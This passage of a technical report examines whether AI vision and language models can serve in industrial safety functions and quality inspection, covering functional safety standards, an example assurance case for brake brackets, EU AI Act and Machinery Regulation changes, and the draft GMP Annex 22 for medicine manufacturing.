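These rates describe random hardware faults, such as a relay whose contacts weld together after years of use. Engineers can estimate them from records of many similar relays and reduce them by fitting a second relay. A systematic fault has a definite cause in the design, the manufacture or the way people operate the system, and it stays until someone removes that cause. A programming error, for example, is in every copy of the program, so replacing the controller doesn't help.

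Systematic faults cannot be given a simple failure rate, so the standards require a disciplined process, with a written specification, reviews, and tests that trace back to each requirement. A higher integrity level requires stricter methods as well as a lower rate of hardware failure.

A model's misses are mostly systematic faults, so a second copy given the same picture and settings misses the same people. If each copy misses one person in 1,000, the pair still misses one in 1,000. Two independent relays that each fail to open once in 1,000 demands would fail together only once in a million.

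### How far apart the numbers are

Suppose a person walks up to a machine 10 times an hour, and a model fails to detect one approach in 1,000. Then

dangerous failures per hour = 10 × 0.001 = 0.01

That is one failure every 100 hours. SIL 2 requires fewer than one in a million hours, so the model's failure rate is 10,000 times the limit. To meet the limit at the same demand rate, the model would have to miss fewer than one approach in 10 million. By the rule for acceptance tests, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million approaches without a miss, or more than 340 years at this machine.

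The comparison only illustrates the scale of the gap. The SIL rate applies to random hardware failures, and a model's misses are not random in that sense. A camera also takes many pictures as someone approaches, so a model that misses the person in one picture may still detect them in another. Even if it misses them in every picture, they may not be hurt.

The average miss rate can also understate the risk to some workers. Suppose one approach in 100 is by a technician who crouches to clear a jam, and the model misses 10% of these approaches and no others. Its overall miss rate is still one in 1,000, but its miss rate for the technician is one in 10. A low enough miss rate would not by itself qualify the model for SIL 2, because the standard also covers how the developers specified, built and checked the model.

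### What TR 5469 and TS 22440 cover

According to ISO/IEC, the established functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid its use. ISO/IEC wrote TR 5469 to fill part of this gap. It offers information but sets no binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how closely they touch the safety function. The factory examples in the last column are illustrations:

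| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | A model stops a robot when it detects a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot decide automatically | A model checks whether a safety sensor's window is dirty |
| B1 | Helps develop a function that can decide automatically | A model writes the robot's stopping logic |
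| B2 | Helps develop a function that cannot decide automatically | A model drafts code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model slows the robot before a person reaches the safety sensor's field |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer writes the shift report |

A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III at any usage level from A1 to C, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. TR 5469 places deep-learning models in Class II or III. It does not classify vision-language models by name, but a model with an undisclosed training set is hard to place in Class II because many of the additional methods involve examining the training data.

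Machine-learning models are harder to test than ordinary software. Programmers usually write code to meet a list of requirements, and a tester can check each one. In machine learning, the choice of training data largely replaces that list, so testers have no separate specification to check. Corrections also interfere with one another. If developers add pictures of people in dark overalls to fix one weakness, the new training may change how well the model detects people behind glass.

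For levels A1 to C, TR 5469 also assumes that all learning happens during development. A hosted model that its provider replaces without notice doesn't fit that assumption in practice, even if each version stays fixed while it runs.

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because the general functional safety standards lack comprehensive requirements for AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. Part 1 contains requirements that engineers should use together with the existing standards, according to the project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 contains guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 3 contains worked examples, and the comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed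 on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change, so a supplier who claims to follow TS 22440 should state which part and which draft.

### Keeping the model outside the safety function

The usual design leaves the protection of people to devices that an independent body has certified for the purpose. A safety laser scanner stops the robot when anything enters its field, and an interlock stops it when someone opens the guard. The model can only add caution:

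robot may run = scanner field clear AND guard closed AND no objection from the model

If the model misses a person, the scanner still stops the robot. If the model freezes or loses its connection, the robot can slow down or carry on, because the scanner alone has to provide the required integrity level. The engineer should calculate the risk as though the model were not there. This arrangement corresponds to usage level C, which covers AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical.

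The design works only if the model can never overrule the scanner. A factory may be tempted to let the model override the scanner when, for example, it detects a pallet. The model's verdict would then determine whether the robot stops for a person standing beside the pallet, which would move the use from level C to level A1.

Slow response is another reason to keep a large model out of the safety function. Engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If a model takes two seconds to answer, the person covers 3.2 metres before the robot begins to brake.

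Added caution can reduce output, because false alarms stop production. A model that checks ten pictures a second and raises a false alarm on one in 1,000 would interrupt the robot 36 times an hour if the errors were independent. Operators would soon look for a way to switch the model off, and some might bypass the scanner as well. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces the interruptions, and slowing the robot disrupts production less than stopping it.

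A human supervisor can't fully replace a certified device either. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a cautious automated car because he doesn't know the road is icy. In a factory, an operator who can't see why the robot stopped may press reset while a colleague is still behind it.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes much the same arrangement for foundation models in physical systems generally. A monitor would watch the learned controller and switch to a simpler, verified one when it detects unsafe behaviour. The paper also recommends that a perception model report "unknown" instead of presenting a doubtful guess as fact. It is a research agenda and doesn't measure how well the design works.

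TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, so a monitor should not depend on the model's own confidence. A second model trained on similar data is also a poor check. A light curtain or a force sensor works on a different physical principle, so it is less likely to miss the same person the model misses.

Independent safeguards are even more important when a model controls the robot's movements. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 such models against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety and response time. Even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. A language model helped make the 48,276 individual judgements, so single ratings are less certain than the overall result, although the researchers validated the judgements against those of experts.

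### An assurance case for brake parts

A brake part has no scanner to step in at the last moment, but the same principle applies, because a different kind of test can back up the camera. An assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, shows how much each check has to contribute. (Whether the law treats the inspection station as a safety component is a separate matter.)

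Suppose a factory makes 400,000 cast-iron brake brackets a year, and about 200 of them have a crack longer than 2 mm. A camera station with a vision-language model inspects every bracket. So does an eddy-current tester, which uses a changing magnetic field to create currents in the metal and detects how cracks disturb them. The safety analysis allows an average of one cracked bracket to leave the factory every ten years.

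**Claim.** On average, no more than 0.1 brackets a year leave the factory with a crack longer than 2 mm.

**Context.** The claim covers one bracket design from one foundry, inspected clean and dry in a fixed position under a specified lamp, using a specified model version, prompt and threshold. It does not cover cracks inside the metal.

**Sub-claims and evidence.** The argument has four parts:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
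|---|---|
| The eddy-current tester misses no more than 0.5% of cracked brackets | 598 cracked brackets tested without a miss |
| The camera station misses no more than 10% of the cracked brackets that the tester misses | 29 such brackets inspected without a miss |
| No flagged bracket returns to the good ones | A locked reject bin, with a count that has to match the number of flagged brackets |
| Conditions stay as they were in the tests | Daily checks with known cracked brackets, and monitoring for drift |

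The numbers of brackets follow from the rule for acceptance tests. Together, the first two sub-claims give

cracked brackets leaving per year = 200 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.1

**Doubts.** The second sub-claim is the weakest. The eddy-current tester misses at most one cracked bracket a year, so collecting 29 that it missed would take at least 29 years. The factory can't use ordinary cracked brackets instead, because the cracks that the tester misses may also be the hardest for the camera to detect. Very short or tightly closed cracks are likely to be hard for both. If the camera missed half of these brackets instead of a tenth, up to 0.5 a year would leave the factory, five times the limit.

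Engineers could prepare 29 brackets with cracks where the eddy-current probe works poorly, such as near an edge. Results from these brackets would support the sub-claim only as far as the prepared cracks resemble real ones. Otherwise the factory needs a better eddy-current test, a third check or a bracket that tolerates a small crack. Redesigning the bracket would be the best option under IEC 61508's order of measures, because its safety would no longer depend on finding every crack.

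Writing the doubts down also keeps engineers from counting the same evidence twice, as they would if they used the eddy-current tester to decide which test brackets were cracked.

### Where an undisclosed training set breaks the case

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a widely used method for the machine-learning part of such a case in 2021. They called it AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, and each produces evidence that later stages rely on. The table applies them to the camera station, first with a detector that the factory trained on its own pictures and then with a hosted vision-language model:

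| AMLAS stage | What the factory has to show | Factory's own detector | Hosted model, training set undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | The camera's share of the overall claim | Possible | Possible |
| 2. Safety requirements | A measurable limit: 10% misses, for every crack position and permitted brightness | Possible | Possible |
| 3. Data management | Suitable data for training, tuning and final verification | Possible for the factory's own pictures | Possible only for the factory's own pictures, which did not train the model |
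| 4. Model learning | How the developers chose and trained the model, with their internal test results | Possible from the training records | Possible only for the prompt, reference images and threshold |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the limit on data that its developers did not use | Possible | Possible if the provider has never received the pictures |
| 6. Deployment | The complete station meets the limit and handles errors safely | Possible | Possible while the provider keeps the version unchanged |

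The factory cannot complete stage 3 of AMLAS, which assesses whether the data are relevant to the task, complete, accurately labelled and balanced. It cannot tell whether the hosted model's training set contained any cracked iron, or whether captions described hairline cracks as harmless scratches. TR 5469 states that "what is not in the data cannot be learned" and names wrong labels as one of the main causes of errors in learning.

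Stage 4 fails for the same reason. Without the provider's training records, the factory can't explain why the model should generalise from its training pictures to brackets, so it has to rely only on the evidence at stage 5.

Training a detector in the factory does not fully remove the problem. PatchCore relies on an encoder trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs that was not assembled to represent brake parts. But ImageNet is open to inspection, and the factory's own pictures define what counts as a good bracket. Downloading an open model may not help either. OpenAI, for example, published CLIP's weights but not its training set.

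### Whether testing can make up for it

A supplier may argue, with some justification, that the training set is irrelevant if the finished station passes a good test. Factories have never had a record of everything their human inspectors learned, and they judge those inspectors by results. TR 5469 also acknowledges that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that a model learns the intended behaviour. With a fixed camera and a single bracket design, there are also far fewer conditions to test than on a public road.

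But the amount of testing needed depends on the size of the claim. If the camera station had to support the claim alone, it could miss only one in 2,000 cracked brackets, or 0.1 of the 200 a year. Showing that would take 5,990 cracked brackets without a miss, about 30 years' supply. For the 10% share, 29 brackets are enough, provided they are the right ones. Testing can therefore make up for an undisclosed training set when other checks support most of the claim, but not when the model has to support it alone.

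Choosing which brackets to test is also difficult. Someone who knows the training data can aim the test at its gaps, for example by adding rusty brackets if the data contained no rusty castings. Without that knowledge, the engineer has to guess which conditions might cause trouble, and the model may fail on one that nobody thought of. TR 5469 treats tests of the complete system as a complement to more detailed verification, partly because they can uncover hazards that the analysis overlooked.

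Zheng and colleagues make a related objection to relying on the model's test scores, because a strong score does not show that the whole system will fail safely in unforeseen conditions. For the bracket station, this means testing the reject gate with a late answer, a blank picture and an unreadable reply, as well as with cracked brackets.

A factory that accepts the hosted model for its 10% share should still list the undisclosed training set among the doubts in the assurance case. The entry should state what evidence compensates for it, who accepted the remaining risk, and which events would reopen the decision, such as a new model version or a crack that both checks missed.

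## Legal duties in Europe and in regulated industries

A European manufacturer's legal duties depend mainly on what it uses a model for. The central law, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), sets its heaviest duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Since 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has amended the Act by changing the definition of a safety component and removing machinery from most of the Act.

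### Which law applies

A manufacturer can work through these questions:

1. Does the model monitor and evaluate workers? Annex III of the AI Act lists this use as high-risk, and the duties apply from 2 December 2027. A system like DeepHow's, which watches people assemble products, could fall under this heading if a European plant used it to evaluate them.
2. Is the model part of a machine, and does it protect people from that machine? The Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) applies, with extra requirements for high-risk AI by 2 August 2028.
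3. Does the model only check the quality of products? It is not high-risk if a wrong verdict would endanger nobody.
4. Does the model only help with design, for example by writing a CAD program? That use is not high-risk, but the finished product still has to meet the law for its type. If a model drafts a robot's stopping logic, the Machinery Regulation applies to that logic as it would to any other.
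5. Does the factory make medicines or other products with their own manufacturing rules? Those rules apply as well and can be stricter.

Whatever the answers, the company must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate its AI systems. Since July 2026, the law has explicitly stated that the company does not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### When a quality check counts as a safety component

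Under the AI Act, AI in a product is high-risk only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must require a conformity assessment (a check that it meets its legal requirements) by an independent body. A wireless camera that needs an independent assessment only because of its radio does not meet the second condition.

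Under the amended Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if either of these is true:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property
- its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property

The 2024 definition also used the term "safety function" without explaining it, so the first test is now clearer and narrower. The second test has not changed. A new Article 6(1a) exempts AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects of" quality control, automation, convenience and similar purposes. Article 6(1b) overrides that exemption for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

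A pure quality check therefore falls outside. If a model inspecting dashboard trim misses a scratch, a customer gets a scratched dashboard. Recital 7 lets a system's provider determine its intended purpose, which decides the first test, but the second test depends on what happens when the system fails, so the supplier's label alone does not settle the matter.

The brake-bracket station from the earlier assurance case is harder to classify, but it is probably not high-risk. The wording of Article 6(1b) alone would make it a safety component, because a missed crack could injure a driver. However, the station is part of a production machine and never becomes part of the bracket or the car, and the Machinery Regulation mainly addresses the danger a machine poses to people near it. The text does not directly address a check whose failure harms someone who later buys the product. The manufacturer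 should record its reasoning for the classification. It needs the assurance case either way, because it remains responsible for the bracket.

The definition can also cover a model that engineers have deliberately kept outside the technical safety function. For example, the model that slows a robot before a person reaches the safety scanner's field meets the first test if its stated purpose is to reduce the risk of injury, even though its failure endangers nobody because the scanner still works. If its real purpose is to avoid unnecessary stops, it serves to optimise performance and the exemption can apply.

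### Machinery moves to Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. High-risk AI in Section A products, such as medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements directly. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and changes to other laws. The 2026 regulation moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B.

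The requirements for machines will instead come from delegated acts, which are detailed rules that a law empowers the European Commission to adopt. The Commission must use these acts to add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Parliament and the Council of member states have at least two months to object to each act. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

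| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The new definition of a safety component, and the move to Section B |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces Directive 2006/42/EC |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses in Annex III, such as evaluating workers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Section A products, and the deadline for the new machinery requirements to apply |

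Article 10 of the AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data of a high-risk system to meet quality criteria. This will be a problem for anyone who wants to build a hosted model into a safety function, because a machine builder can't show that a training set it has never seen meets those criteria. The missing evidence would then be a legal problem as well as a gap in the assurance case.

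Types of high-risk system already on the market have a grace period under the AI Act until their design changes significantly. This delays only the AI Act's own duties, so machine builders should not assume that the delegated acts will include a similar grace period.

The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes further aviation rules on AI safety components. The regulation sets no requirements for a camera that inspects turbine blades in a factory.

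### Whether a fixed model is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment of safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and of such systems when they are built into a machine (Annex I, Part A). It does not define self-evolving behaviour.

A pretrained model with fixed weights is not self-evolving in the ordinary sense, unlike a detector that keeps learning from new product variants, as Ünal and colleagues suggest for the Silverline cell. A hosted model that its provider replaces from time to time is a borderline case. The phrase could also describe how the behaviour arose, since a fixed model also got its behaviour from training and is just as hard to inspect. The ordinary reading is stronger because the broader one would cover every machine-learning model, so the word "self-evolving" would add nothing,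 though a court or the Commission could decide otherwise.

The answer affects who does the assessment. It may also determine whether the new AI requirements apply, because high-risk status depends on whether a third-party assessment is required.

A model that detects people would probably need an independent assessment even if it is not self-evolving. Protective devices designed to detect people are in Part B of the same annex, and manufacturers may assess those products themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Standards for AI in safety functions are still in preparation.

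### Less paperwork or less protection

The European Union justifies the move by pointing to the overlap between the two laws. A machine builder will have one set of requirements, and eventually one set of standards, instead of two, which helps small companies without a legal department.

The saving is smaller than the phrase "double assessment" suggests, because a second inspection was never required. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a Section A manufacturer already follows the assessment procedure in its own product law, and that assessment covers the AI requirements. Recital 37 of the 2026 regulation describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws without duplicating them. The saving comes mostly from not having to interpret two laws and document compliance with both.

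The text gives some support to the objection that workers lose protection. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and to assign competent people to oversee it. The delegated acts do not have to reflect this article. Workplace safety law still applies to the employer, but it was not written with AI in mind.

Article 25 is also missing from the list. It requires suppliers of AI models to agree in writing what information and technical access they will give to a company that builds a high-risk system on their models. A machine builder may therefore have to negotiate for information that a maker of medical devices can demand by law. The AI Act's separate documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models should fill part of the gap.

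The technical protection could still be the same, because the delegated acts must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. Nobody can judge whether it will be until the Commission has written those acts.

### Medicines: only models with repeatable output

The rules for making medicines, known as good manufacturing practice (GMP), are strictest for quality checks. They classify decisions that directly affect product quality as critical, including whether to release or reject a vial.

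The proposed rules for AI are in *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft from PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates. PIC/S and the European Commission consulted on the draft together. For critical uses, it accepts only models that are static (they do not learn during use) and deterministic (identical inputs give identical outputs). It concludes that generative AI and large language models should not be used for critical work. They may be used for non-critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

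The kinds of model in earlier sections would fare as follows. The draft does not name most of them, so the last column applies its criteria:

| Model | Learns during use | Same output for the same picture | Critical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore with a fixed memory bank | No | Yes | Allowed after testing |
| Contrastive model with fixed phrases | No | Yes | Apparently allowed after testing |
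| Detector that learns continuously | Yes | Not over time | Excluded |
| Multimodal language model | Usually not | Often not | Excluded by name |

A factory could run a language model on its own computer with all randomness switched off. The model might then be static and deterministic, which would remove the draft's stated reason for excluding it. The exclusion would still apply, because it covers language models as a group.

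### A vial-inspection camera under the draft

Suppose a company wants a camera station to find cracks, particles and badly seated stoppers in glass vials on two filling lines. The station uses a contrastive model, which scores each vial by comparing its image with fixed phrases.

The company first has to describe everything the camera may capture, including rare variations, and divide it into subgroups. For example, three defect types on two lines make six subgroups. Each subgroup needs enough test vials for adequate statistical confidence, and the acceptance criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces.

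If inspectors now catch 90% of the defects in every subgroup, the rule from the acceptance test requires 29 defective vials per subgroup without a miss, or 174 in total. But the company has to measure that 90% first. If inspectors found 90 of 100 known defective vials, their true rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. A cautious company would use the top of that range, 95%, which requires 59 vials per subgroup, or 354 in total.

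Like the acceptance test described earlier, the draft calls for verified labels and generally keeps vials used in training out of the final test. It adds stricter controls on the test data:

- The test pictures should sit in one repository with no copies elsewhere, and the system should log every access.
- People who have seen the test data should not train the model, or should do so only alongside a colleague who has not seen them.
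- Test pictures made with generative AI are not recommended and need a full justification.

During the test, the system should log a confidence score for each verdict and the features that led to it, for example as a heat map. Reviewers can then see whether the model rejected a vial because of the crack or because of a reflection beside it. The draft also suggests an "undecided" result when confidence is very low, like the "cannot tell" answer recommended earlier for language models.

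Once the station is running, the company has to monitor its performance and any drift in the pictures. A new glass supplier changes the objects being photographed, so someone has to assess whether the model needs retesting and justify any decision not to retest it.

A company may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it then has to monitor that person's training and consistency. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case that shows the weakness of relying on human review. A client's AI tool graded the risk of production incidents, and staff approved each grade. Only a comparison by site revealed that the tool never graded incidents at one packaging site "high". It had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site and relied on words such as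 "sterile". Reviewers of vial inspections could likewise approve each verdict without noticing that the model hardly ever finds particles on one of the production lines.

### Whether language models will be allowed

ISPE (2025), an association of pharmaceutical engineers, objected to the exclusion and asked regulators to allow generative and continuously learning models in critical uses when a company can justify them with a risk assessment. It also argued that risk is a matter of degree, so a split between critical and non-critical uses is too crude, and that the draft does not define "direct impact". The missing definition affects the vial line. If a language model only describes vials that the station has already rejected, its text might count as non-critical until someone uses it to decide whether the rest of the batch is safe.

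The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' group is drafting the annex, has been reconsidering it. EMA (2026) reported in notes from a February meeting that the draft had received about 1,300 comments and that regulators had no position yet on the industry's requests. The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented on the first day, and the drafting group met in private on the second. According to the event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA asked how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, how reliably guardrails (controls around a model) can catch invented data, and whether there are critical decisions for which no safeguards would be enough.

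In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) takes the workshop as a sign that the exclusion may not survive, though he acknowledges that this is his own reading. He also argues that lifting the exclusion would not solve much, because foundation models have trouble meeting the draft's other requirements. Users can't prove that the test data were absent from an undisclosed training set, a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, its confidence may be unrelated to the facts, and a provider can change a hosted model without notice.

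The first objection is weaker for inspection than for documents, because a factory can test with new pictures from its own line, and the draft allows a company to collect its test data after training has finished. The objection about hosted models is harder to answer. A company that cannot detect changes to a model cannot put it under change control, so it would need a contract that guarantees a fixed version.

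The United States has so far taken a different approach. In April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write specifications, procedures and production records. The National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring the company's quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The case concerned documents, but if the FDA applied the same requirement to every result from a vial-inspection camera, automatic inspection would save little work. The article notes that it is unclear how much review is enough.

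Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online. In February, EMA said it expected to publish the final document by the end of the year. The inspectors' current plan, which Drapeau cites, is to give the Commission a final text in the fourth quarter, so publication could come later. The draft is not binding, but existing GMP rules on computerised systems still apply. A company ordering a vial line now would be safest using a fixed model that gives repeatable scores and keeping any language model out of the decision to release a vial.
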